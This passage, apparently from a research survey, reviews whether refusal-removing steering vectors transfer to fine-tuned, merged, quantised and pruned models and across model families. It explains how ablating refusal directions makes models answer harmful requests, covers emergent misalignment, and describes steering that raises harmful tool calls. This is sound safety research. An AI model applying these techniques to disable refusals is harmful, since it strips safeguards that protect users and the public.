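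Running each base model and its chat version on identical text, as Ward and colleagues did, would help separate the explanations. If the base direction computed this way removed refusal in the chat model, the earlier failure would have come from how the direction was measured. If it worked in the base model but still failed in the chat model, chat training must have changed what refusal depends on.

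## Transfer to fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions of a model

People often fine-tune open-weight chat models, merge them with other models or compress them, then publish the results. Anyone can apply the original model's jailbreak steering vector directly to these derivatives, and it should still work if the refusal direction has barely moved and the derivative still depends on it. Researchers have measured how far the refusal direction moves in a wide range of derivatives, but most of their tests of whether an old vector still works concern behaviours other than refusal.

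### Refusal directions as fingerprints

The widest survey comes from a study of model ownership, Xu and Sheng's *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the refusal direction to identify which released model an unlabelled one descends from. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, at the final token in every layer. They scaled each layer's direction to length 1 and averaged the directions over the middle 90% of the layers to get a single vector, the model's fingerprint.

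They started from seven released chat models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and collected popular derivatives of them from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The table shows the cosine similarity between the fingerprints of a derivative and its original, across the seven originals.

| Kind of derivative | What its maker did | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | Stored each weight with less precision | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
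| Adapter | Trained small add-on matrices and left the original weights alone | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained the model further on example replies | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Merged | Combined the weights with another model's | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

In Xu and Sheng's results, all seven merges, two of the fine-tuned models and, narrowly, one adapter fall below 0.80, although the two authors write that standard derivatives stay above it. Measurement noise explains little of the loss, because a fingerprint from 500 prompts already had a similarity above 0.98 with the one from all 10,000.

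The similarities between eight models trained independently by different organisations were all between −0.02 and 0.03, about what chance would give. These models don't share coordinates, so the result doesn't show whether they represent refusal in related ways.

The method matched all 76 derivatives in the main test to the right family. But a correct match only required a derivative's refusal direction to be more similar to the original model's than to those of five unrelated models. Similarity to the unrelated models was close to zero, so the direction could have changed a lot and still been matched correctly.

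Pruning and distillation, two harsher changes, moved the steering vector much further. Xu and Sheng compared several relatives of Llama-3.1 8B with its quantised copy, which is a good stand-in for the original. A pruned version, which had many of its weights deleted, had a similarity of only 0.30. A distilled version, trained to imitate a stronger model, had 0.57. However, this distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was built from Llama's base model and not its chat model, so some of its distance from the chat model may not come from distillation.

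Compression can leave the refusal direction almost unchanged or nearly replace it, depending on the method. Of all the changes surveyed, quantisation alters the direction least and pruning most.

Xu and Sheng also tested two versions whose makers had deliberately weakened refusal. The similarities fell to 0.47 and 0.50. They suggest that such a drop could help investigators detect safety tampering, but its size is hard to interpret. Both altered models came from Llama-3 8B, while the study's list of originals includes only Llama-3.1 models, so part of the drop may come from the difference between the two releases.

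Part of it may also follow mathematically from the edit. If someone permanently ablates a direction at every layer, activations have no component along it, so the refusal direction computed from the edited model must be perpendicular to the removed one, even if little else has changed.

All these figures describe geometric similarity. Xu and Sheng never applied a vector from an original model to a derivative, so they did not measure behavioural transfer. Their fingerprint also averages over most of the model's layers, while a jailbreak steering vector usually comes from one layer, where the similarity could be higher or lower.

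### What a lower cosine does to an old vector

We can still roughly estimate how much such a change would weaken an attack that reuses the old vector. If refusal in the derivative depends only on its native direction, and the old vector has a cosine similarity of c with that direction, then the old vector's component along it is c when both have length 1.

Take the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B in the survey, where c was 0.73. An attacker who adds the old vector needs 1/0.73, or 1.37, times the strength to get the full push along the native direction. But the old vector also has a part at right angles to the native direction, with length

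√(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68

and the extra strength stretches this to 0.94. The attacker gets the same push against refusal, along with a sideways disturbance almost as large, which may damage the output.

Ablating the old vector would remove c² of the signal, here 53%, and leave 47%. Whether this prevents refusal depends on how strong the signal must be to trigger one. Suppose harmful requests measure 8 units along the native direction and the derivative refuses anything above 5. Ablating the old vector leaves about 3.7 units, so the model answers. If the threshold were 3, the model would still refuse.

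With the threshold at 5, an old vector works whenever its cosine with the native direction is above about 0.61. Every entry in the table passes, but the pruned model doesn't, because a cosine of 0.30 leaves 7.3 of the 8 units. The threshold is invented, but an attack with a similarity of 0.7 could clearly keep nearly all of its success or lose nearly all of it, rather than keeping 70%.

### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

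Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked how the refusal direction changed during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general conversations, none of them chosen for being harmful. At several points during training, they recomputed the direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original.

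The direction drifted throughout training in all three models, but it changed most sharply in the first epoch, so even brief fine-tuning may affect transfer. In the two Llama models, the drift grew with depth, so an early-layer vector from before fine-tuning might stay closer to the fine-tuned model's own vector than a late-layer one. In Qwen, the drift was largest in the middle layers but also strong near the output. The study plots the cosine similarities but doesn't list their values, so they are hard to compare with those in the fingerprint survey.

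Du, Fan and colleagues suspected that the drift was one reason why fine-tuned models become less safe. To test this, they added a penalty to training. For each token in the training replies, they measured how far its activation extended along the original refusal direction before training, and penalised any change from that value:

penalty = | x(now) · r̂ − x(before) · r̂ |

summed over all layers. They tried a light penalty throughout training, and also a strong one at the start followed by ordinary training. In a further version, they combined the early penalty with 1,000 safety examples.

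The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. An attack counts as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, no penalty | Light penalty throughout | Strong early penalty | Early penalty and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
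| Llama-3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

The penalty reduced the drift and the attack success rate, and the models still learned the reasoning task. Llama-2's accuracy on that task rose from 41.6% to 66.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 66.4% with the early penalty.

This supports a link between drift and lost safety, but it doesn't isolate the refusal direction as the cause. The researchers report no run in which they held activations steady along a random direction instead, and doing so along any direction might preserve some of the model's earlier behaviour. The safety examples also account for part of the improvement, since adding them to Llama-2 without any penalty cut attack success from 61.2% to 35.3%.

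Fine-tuning also changes how much an attacker can gain from a vector. The fine-tuned models complied with most of the attacks without any steering, so a vector can add less to those attacks. On a judge model's harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, fine-tuning raised the average for Llama-2's replies from 1.03 to 2.02 on one set of plain requests, but from 1.01 to 4.29 on one of the jailbreaks. The fine-tuned model probably still refused most of those plain requests, so a vector that still worked could make its replies to them much more harmful.

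Du, Fan and colleagues didn't ablate the old direction in their fine-tuned models, which would have shown whether it still worked. No published study seems to have tested how one jailbreak steering vector from a released chat model affects behaviour across a large set of community derivatives. Xu and Sheng's collection would suit such a test, with each derivative's native direction and a random one for comparison. For now, the best evidence comes from vectors for other behaviours.

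### Maths vectors swapped between versions

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. They froze the model, added one adjustable vector at each layer, and tuned the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of computing them as differences of means. They then moved each complete set of vectors into other versions of the same model.

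The table gives the retention ratio for each transfer. A negative value means that the model did worse than with no vectors.

| Family | Target | Vectors from base | Vectors from chat | Vectors from maths version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Base | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| | Chat | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| | Maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| | Chat | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
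| | Maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Base | 1.00 | 0.28 | – |
| | Chat | 0.74 | 1.00 | – |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the directions behind the improvement are "largely preserved" when developers train a model further. That is a generous reading because, although thirteen of the fourteen transfers helped, the median ratio was only 0.34. Vectors from the 7-billion-parameter maths model gave the base model 74% of its possible gain but made the chat model worse.

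Vectors from the base model worked fairly well in the chat model (0.94, 0.55 and 0.74), but vectors from the chat model scored only 0.28 to 0.38 in the base model. The base model's refusal direction mostly failed in the chat model, so results for one behaviour may not predict results for another well.

There is reason to expect refusal vectors to transfer better than these maths vectors. Training fits the maths vectors closely to one model and adjusts each layer's vector to work with the others, so a small change to the model could upset that fit. A refusal vector computed as a difference of means only records where activations already lie. But some of the maths vectors' effects are very simple. In the 7-billion-parameter maths model, a vector trained at the last layer alone mostly made answers more likely to open with the word "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters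 of the vector's benefit. If the transferred sets rely partly on simple effects like this, some of their gain may carry over without any shared reasoning mechanism.

### Directions that make a model misaligned

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Different datasets can produce it in the same original model, so it is a good test of whether separately fine-tuned versions share a direction.

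*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5 14B's chat model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. All three kinds of training moved the model's activations in nearly the same direction. An index of agreement between them averaged 0.90 and was between 0.84 and 0.94 at each of 24 layers, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

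A direction from one fine-tuned model can also work in another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, cite earlier work that found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and suppressed misaligned behaviour across those models. This is evidence of behavioural transfer for misalignment, not for refusal.

Nadaf also tested directions from the original chat model in a fine-tuned version. He had the original model read identical replies after instructions that described the speaker as reckless or cautious, and extracted a small group of directions from the difference. Adding them to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45%. Removing them from a fine-tuned, misaligned model while it answered questions cut its misalignment by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while removing random directions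 had no such effect. Most of the misalignment remained. It may depend on other directions, or removing directions while the model answers may be too weak.

The shared direction may come from the same model components in each version. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a smaller Qwen chat model on the same three topics and looked for the attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that contributed most to each version's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

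They then replaced the output of those three heads in one version with the output from another. This recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned replies to aligned ones, so the heads were partly interchangeable. The test used only nine prompts, and all the replies came from the medical model, so it may exaggerate how alike the versions are.

Vectors can also transfer from a derived model back to the original. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, ran it and the original on the same prompts, and averaged the difference between their activations. They amplified this difference, added it to the original model, and gave the steered model harmful requests from two public test sets.

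Without the vectors, the original model answered almost none of these requests harmfully. With them, it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. It also answered some requests that the fine-tuned model refused. By the definition used here, these are jailbreak steering vectors, although they came from code rather than refusals.

Each vector is the difference between the two models, so adding it to the original pushes that model towards the derivative. Amplifying the vector may explain why the steered model went further than the derivative. The experiment did not test the vector on a third version that wasn't used to produce it, as an attacker with an old vector and a new derivative would have to do.

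### When refusal comes back by another route

A modified version of a model can also stop depending on the original refusal direction. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) permanently edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to remove or weaken the refusal direction. They then trained the edited models further on ordinary data. The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%.

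Supervised fine-tuning brought the average refusal rate back to 61%, although the researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. The rate ranged from 45% in Llama-3 8B to 86% in Qwen3 14B, and in SOLAR 10.7B it returned to slightly above its original level. Reinforcement learning left the average at 7%, but it used different data and settings, so we can't attribute the difference to the training method.

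The same supervised training hardly changed refusal in models without the edit, where the average went from 90% to 94%. Du, Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found a loss of safety, but they used different data and included jailbreak attacks. Fine-tuning therefore has no single effect on refusal, and we can't predict how a derivative will behave just from knowing that it was fine-tuned.

When refusals returned after further training, the models were refusing in a different way, with the edit largely intact. Glass and colleagues compared the weights before and after this training and found that it had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. They also measured how strongly the weights wrote along the old refusal direction. Supervised fine-tuning restored this strength by about 1% on average and never by more than 2%.

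In the three Llama models, whose refusal direction the researchers had removed completely, the fine-tuned weights write along the old direction at only 1% or 2% of their original strength. Ablating it again would therefore remove almost nothing and could hardly stop the refusals. Subtracting the direction might still have some effect, since later layers could respond to a shift that the model no longer produces itself. Glass and colleagues expect that steering along the old direction would fail, but they didn't test it.

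## Mapping a steering vector from one model into another

A steering vector must be mapped before it can be used in a model that a different company trained from scratch. In the main test of this with ordinary concepts, sentiment and truthfulness vectors mapped from one model family to another mostly had between half and three quarters of the effect of the target model's own directions.

### Why copying a vector fails

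Activations can differ in length between models, with 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2 9B. Even when the lengths match, the same position can mean different things. Suppose one model stores sentiment in its first number and formality in its second, and another model does the reverse. Adding the vector (1, 0) makes the first model's text more cheerful and the second's more formal. Real models spread each concept over thousands of numbers, and nothing in training makes two models spread it the same way.

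Activations also differ in scale between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found typical activation lengths of about 10 in a Llama model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model. A steering vector large enough to overwhelm the Llama model would therefore have no noticeable effect on the Gemma model.

### Affine maps and the offset that cancels

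An affine map multiplies an activation by a matrix, which is a table of weights that mixes its numbers, and then adds a fixed offset:

h(target) ≈ M h(source) + b

To fit the map, researchers run both models on the same texts, record the activations, and choose the matrix M and offset b that best predict the target's activations from the source's. A map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has nearly 17 million weights, so researchers usually penalise large weights (ridge regression) to avoid overfitting the texts. The texts need not relate to the concept that the vector represents.

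Take an invented pair of models with two numbers per activation. The target's first number is 4 times the source's first number plus 10, and the second number is the same in both. In the source, positive reviews average (3, 2) and negative ones (2, 1), so the sentiment vector is (1, 1). The map sends the two averages to (22, 2) and (18, 1), and their difference is (4, 1). The offset of 10 has disappeared because it moved both averages equally. In general, if a steering vector v moves the source from h to h + v, the prediction for the target moves by

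[M(h + v) + b] − [M h + b] = M v

So mapping a steering vector requires only the matrix. In this example, adding the offset would turn the vector for positive sentiment into (14, 1) and its exact opposite into (6, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.97. A researcher would then push the target model in nearly the same direction whether they wanted cheerful or gloomy text.

### Why probes follow a different rule

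A probe reads a concept by multiplying an activation by a list of weights w and summing, which gives a score, w · h. In the target, only the target's activations are available, so we need the reverse map, which predicts the source's activations from them:

h(source) ≈ N h(target) + c

Substituting this into the score gives

w · h(source) ≈ w · (N h(target) + c) = (Nᵀ w) · h(target) + w · c

Here Nᵀ is the transpose of N, which is N with its rows and columns swapped. Moving a matrix from one side of a dot product to the other always transposes it. The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher. The probe's weights in the target are therefore Nᵀ w.

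In the invented pair, the probe (1, 1) becomes (¼, 1), while the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (4, 1). The target stretches the first number fourfold, so a push along it must be four times as large to be equivalent, and a reading of it must be divided by four. Mapping a probe with the steering vector's rule can reverse the order in which it ranks two inputs. For example, two reviews at (3, 0) and (0, 5) score 3 and 5 in the source. In the target they are at (22, 0) and (10, 5). The correct probe scores them 5.5 and 7.5, which keeps their order, but (4, 1) scores them 88 and 45, which reverses it.

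When the two models have activations of different lengths, M has no exact inverse, so researchers often fit N separately.

### Rotations

A rotation is a much more restricted map. It can turn or reflect the whole space, but it keeps every length and angle. Orthogonal Procrustes is the standard method for finding the best rotation. If the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, the map keeps lengths and angles only within the part of the source space that it matches to the target.

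Suppose that in the source the sentiment vector is (1, 1) and the truthfulness vector is (1, −1), at right angles to it. The stretch in the example turns them into (4, 1) and (4, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.88. No rotation can do this, because it would have to keep the right angle. The best rotation for these two vectors leaves them where they are, so the sentiment vector arrives in the target as (1, 1). That has a fairly good cosine of 0.86 with the correct answer, (4, 1). But

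(1, 1) = 0.625 × (4, 1) − 0.375 × (4, −1)

so adding it would make the target more positive and also noticeably less truthful.

A rotation has advantages over a full matrix. It has about half as many free parameters, and because its inverse is its transpose, the same matrix maps both probes and steering vectors. A rotation that works is also more informative, because it means that the two models arrange their concepts in the same shape.

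### Do models converge on the same representations?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, gives a theoretical reason to expect such maps to exist. Under this hypothesis, models converge towards one shared representation of the world as they grow, even if some learned from text and others from images, because both kinds of data reflect the same world.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) make a more limited proposal, that an affine map connects the activations of two models that share a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and were trained on the same data. An affine map can stretch the space, so the same concepts could still have quite different shapes in the two models.

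The argument for a linear map is that both models express their activations as combinations of the same underlying features, but each has room for only a lower-dimensional projection of the full feature space. A map could then take an activation from the source's projection back to the full space and project it into the target's, and both steps are linear. This requires the two models to activate the same features equally strongly on the same text. It also requires the source's projection to keep everything the target needs, which is doubtful when the source is much smaller.

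To test the idea, Bello and colleagues took feature dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B and 9B, each with 16,384 entries, and used a linear map to predict the smaller model's dictionary from the larger one's. The total error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices. They call this strong evidence, but it may be no evidence at all, because unrelated dictionaries could give about the same error. If each entry has length 1, as is usual, the smaller model's dictionary has size √16,384 = 128. Fitting completely unrelated entries with 3,584 free inputs would leave about 78% of the squared size unexplained, an error of 113. The random matrices may have had a larger error only because their numbers were larger. The steering experiments are a better test.

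### Moving vectors from small models to larger ones

A precursor steered models with a matrix instead of a vector. A model chooses its next word by comparing its last activation with a vector for each word, called an output embedding. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a matrix that shifts all the output embeddings towards a style. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this cut the average probability of toxic output from 52% to 13%. They report that a formula can convert the trained matrix for use in models of other sizes without more training.

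Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, moved steering vectors between models of the same family. They had noticed that the token embeddings of such models usually have similar relative positions. For the same 20,000 tokens, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings in each model, then correlated these similarities across models. The correlations were strong for most pairs of GPT-2 models and for the output embeddings of Llama-3 models, but weak for Gemma-2.

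They then fitted a linear map on the output embeddings of 100,000 tokens, without running either model on any text. They used it to map vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 models into the 8-billion-parameter one. The vectors covered behaviours such as sycophancy, hallucination and preferring immediate rewards. In most cases, the mapped vectors changed the larger model's answers to multiple-choice questions in much the same way as its own vectors did. The plots compare the mapped vectors with the larger model's own but not with random directions.

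It is slightly surprising that this works, because the map is fitted on output embeddings, which are applied to activations in the same way as probes. Such a map should transfer probes correctly, but it will transfer steering vectors correctly only if it is close to a rotation, perhaps with uniform scaling. The success of the Llama transfers is therefore a hint that models within that family differ by roughly a rotation.

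*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* covers one pair of models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Bello and colleagues fitted affine maps on ten million tokens of general text, with chat data mixed in for the instruction-tuned versions. Mapped vectors could, for example, make the larger model write about dogs. On most of the multiple-choice tasks that Tan and colleagues had collected, the larger model's answers under mapped vectors correlated highly with its answers under native vectors. The paper's formula for the mapped vector includes the map's offset, although the derivation above shows it should be left out. Since the mapped vectors worked, the offset may have been small compared with the vectors.

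*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports similar success with the same Gemma pair, using vectors that change the language of the reply. It also reports moving probes between two small Pythia models.

All of this evidence comes from pairs within one family, where the models share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Bello and colleagues note that a concurrent study had mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear map.

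### How far a rotation gets across families

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation is enough to map vectors between models of different families. They used 17 base models from the Pythia, Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, forming 56 source–target pairs. For every word in each model, they computed a vector giving the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word at the current position or later. They fitted one rotation per pair on the vectors for 6,000 words and tested it on the vectors for 300 words with different stems.

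Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow recorded how each steering vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, then correlated the changes from the mapped vector with those from the target model's own vector.

| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Linear map (ridge regression) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
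| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0.00 or below | 0.00 or below |

The rotation's score was 92% of the linear map's at both depths. This compares the two maps and doesn't mean that a mapped vector has 92% of the native vector's effect. A correlation also shows only that the same words rise and fall, not how large the effect is.

The rotation fell short mostly because it doesn't stretch the space. When Murphy and Brostow also rescaled the space using the spread of each model's activations, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.77, almost as high as the linear map's.

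Normalisation partly explains why a rotation can map one model's activations so closely onto another's. Training alone doesn't explain this, because in theory the usual training objective determines a model's representations only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate. But each layer divides an activation by its length before processing it. A rotation preserves lengths, while a stretch changes some more than others, and the model's weights can't undo that afterwards. So the angles between directions in a model are part of how it works.

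This holds for one model at a time, though, and doesn't explain why two models should have similar angles. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the normalisation in a small image model, the rotation did no worse relative to the linear map. They conjecture that the angles agree because the models learned relations among the same things in the world, but they leave testing this to others.

The method also transferred vectors to models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a Llama model trained only on text and rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures. That model then reported an elephant in a photo of a dog. The transfer was much weaker for image classifiers trained without text. The rotated vectors had 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and those transferred with the linear map had only 27%.

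Single words are an easy case because every model has to represent them to write, whereas truthfulness doesn't correspond to any single word.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in three families

Sadeghi and Becker ran the most careful comparison across families, using the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. They mapped vectors from each model into each of the others. This gives six ordered pairs and, with two concepts, twelve cases.

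They fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text with no truth or sentiment labels. For truthfulness they used the true and false answers in TruthfulQA, and for sentiment, 2,000 Yelp reviews.

The steering vector was the ordinary difference of means. The probe, built from the same data, started from that difference but gave less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary widely, because that variation makes scores unreliable. Even within one model, the best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. In Gemma, the difference of means barely detected truthfulness (an AUC of 0.60), but adding it still changed which answers the model favoured.

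Some steering vectors disturb a model more than others of the same length. To compare them fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each vector changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, then compared vectors at strengths that caused equal disturbance. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the best false one, and the effect on sentiment as the change in the odds of positive words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

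The table gives the retention ratios. For probes, the ratio compares how far each AUC is above chance.

| Source → target | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
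| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Probes kept 81% to 91%, and steering vectors kept 44% to 93%, with a median of 67%. The steering vector kept less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was sentiment, mapped from Llama to Qwen.

Before running the tests, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a concept strongly shared at 0.8 or above and weakly shared below 0.5. By these rules, two sentiment cases were strongly shared for both probing and steering, one truthfulness case was shared for probing only, and the other nine were inconclusive. Most of these were inconclusive because the steering ratio fell between the two thresholds, which are round numbers with no deeper justification. The vectors in these cases still had a substantial effect in the target model, but the results don't sort the model pairs into clear types.

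The gap between probes and steering vectors is uncertain, partly because of how the probes were measured. The native probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and so close to the maximum of 1, a probe can lose a third of its power to separate the classes while its AUC changes little. On a scale without a maximum, the mapped probes kept 65% to 79% of that power and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases, rather than 11. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so one model's quirks affect many of them.

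Poor maps could account for some of the lost steering effect. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on texts about the two concepts. They explained the least for truthfulness, where steering also transferred worst. A map fitted on more relevant text might do better, so these ratios are not an upper limit on what can transfer.

Sadeghi and Becker found the same gap for a third concept, questions that a model can't answer. Their vector makes a model say "I don't know" more often. When moved to another model, it kept 30% to 79% of the native vector's effect on wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, while the matching probes kept 89% to 96%.

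Sadeghi and Becker's controls confirmed that the choice between the two transfer rules matters in practice. Steering vectors moved by the rule for probes had a smaller effect in all 12 cases, and Gemma's truthfulness vector pushed Llama slightly towards false answers. Probes moved into Gemma by the rule for steering vectors performed close to chance. A rotation transferred probes about as well as the full linear maps in 10 cases and worse in the two sentiment cases with Gemma as the target. Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with the rotation.

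The experiment also shows that vectors can differ in direction but have similar effects. The sentiment vectors mapped from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no higher than those of vectors built from shuffled labels. They still had about 70% of that vector's steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, so the cosine mainly measured agreement along those directions.

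### PRISM: precision, language and size

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer for harmful tool calls. A response counted as a violation if it proposed a working call that would advance a harmful request, such as screening out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, even if the accompanying text refused. The steering direction came from averaging activations, with more weight on requests that more often led to violations. Adding this direction should raise the violation rate and subtracting it should lower the rate.

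Their precision test transferred labels instead of a vector. They ran a copy of each model compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4 and recorded which requests led it to misbehave. They then used those labels with the full-precision model's activations to compute a direction for the full-precision model. These directions worked about as well as ones built from the full-precision model's own behaviour, with effects that differed by at most 1.8 percentage points. The method is useful when a model misbehaves too rarely to provide examples, because the compressed copy misbehaved more often in two of the three families.

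Bonás and colleagues computed a direction in each of five languages and applied each direction in all five. Applying a direction in a different language raised violations in nearly all of the 20 combinations. In Qwen3.5 9B, the effect was at least as large in other languages (64 points) as in the original language (59), but in Llama-3.1 8B it was only about half as large (14 against 24). A direction computed from all five languages together cut Llama's violations by 22 points in Arabic, which was not one of the five, although this result comes from just 11 test scenarios.

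To transfer directions between model sizes, they fitted a linear map on harmless tool-use requests and dropped the offset, as the derivation requires. The table shows how many percentage points each direction added to the larger model's violation rate.

| Source → target | Mapped direction | Native direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B → 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3 8B → 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
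| Llama-3.1 8B → 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The retention ratio for Qwen would be 86, which means only that the native direction failed. The larger Qwen model rarely made harmful calls in the validation data, so the recipe probably had too few examples, as it did for refusals in Bashkir. In such cases, a vector from a smaller related model can work far better than any computed in the target. The Llama comparison is uneven for a different reason, because the researchers tuned each direction's strength separately and the native one ended up with the higher strength.

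Random directions changed the larger models' violation rates by less than 2 points, so the mapped directions easily passed the usual control. In a stricter control, a direction built with shuffled violation labels raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rate by 46.5 points, more than the mapped direction's 27.5. That model seems to make more harmful calls when steered along many directions built from real activations, so the increase from the mapped direction is poor evidence that the small model's representation of harmful calls carried over.

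Subtracting the mapped direction reduced violations by 35 points in the same Llama model and by 8 in the larger Ministral. The Llama reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which model judged the responses, and no human checked the labels. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks changed by less than 3 points in every test.

None of these transfers was between model families. They also required full access to the larger model, to record its activations for the map and to choose the steering strength based on its responses.

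## Evidence that refusal directions transfer between model families

Refusal directions can transfer between model families if researchers first fit a map between the two models using prompts run through both. The most detailed evidence comes from Bosco and Srinivasan, who moved refusal directions between models that process text in different ways. In most of their tests, suppressing a transferred direction made the target model answer many more harmful requests than suppressing a random one did. They also conclude that the models share one representation of refusal, but their evidence for this is weaker.

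### Models that do not rely on attention

Llama and Mistral are transformers, in which each token can draw information directly from any earlier token through attention. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Later tokens receive information about earlier ones only through this summary. For each new token, the model computes a "step size" that sets how much the token changes the summary. RWKV-6 also keeps a running summary, but it mixes each token with the one just before it and has no step size. Zamba2 is a hybrid, with Mamba units in most of its 81 layers and attention in only 13.

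Like transformers, the other models build up their activations layer by layer, so researchers can compute a difference of means in any of them. Bosco and Srinivasan found that when they computed a direction from the accumulated activations and added it to make a model refuse, the output usually became gibberish. A direction computed from what a single layer added worked much better. For the non-transformers, they therefore moved directions into the contributions of particular components. Zamba2 has two such components, its attention units and its Mamba units.

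### How a map can build the target's own direction

Refusal directions seem to need a map between activation spaces to transfer between model families. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied its best refusal vector directly to Llama-3 8B, which Bosco and Srinivasan cite as a failed transfer. In their own models, an unmapped source direction was almost at right angles to the target model's refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.01.

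One study ran two models on the same harmful and harmless prompts and used the paired activations to fit a linear map from one model's activations to the target model's. The study acknowledged that a map this flexible might construct the target's own refusal direction, in which case a successful jailbreak would not prove that the two models share a representation of refusal.

The formula for ridge regression shows how this could happen. Whatever source vector goes into the map, the result is a weighted sum of the target's own activations:

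transferred vector = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is the target's activation on prompt i, and the weight cᵢ depends only on the source vector and the source model's activations. If the source vector is a refusal direction, harmful prompts should mostly get positive weights and harmless ones negative weights. The target's native direction is also a weighted sum of the yᵢ, with one weight for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones.

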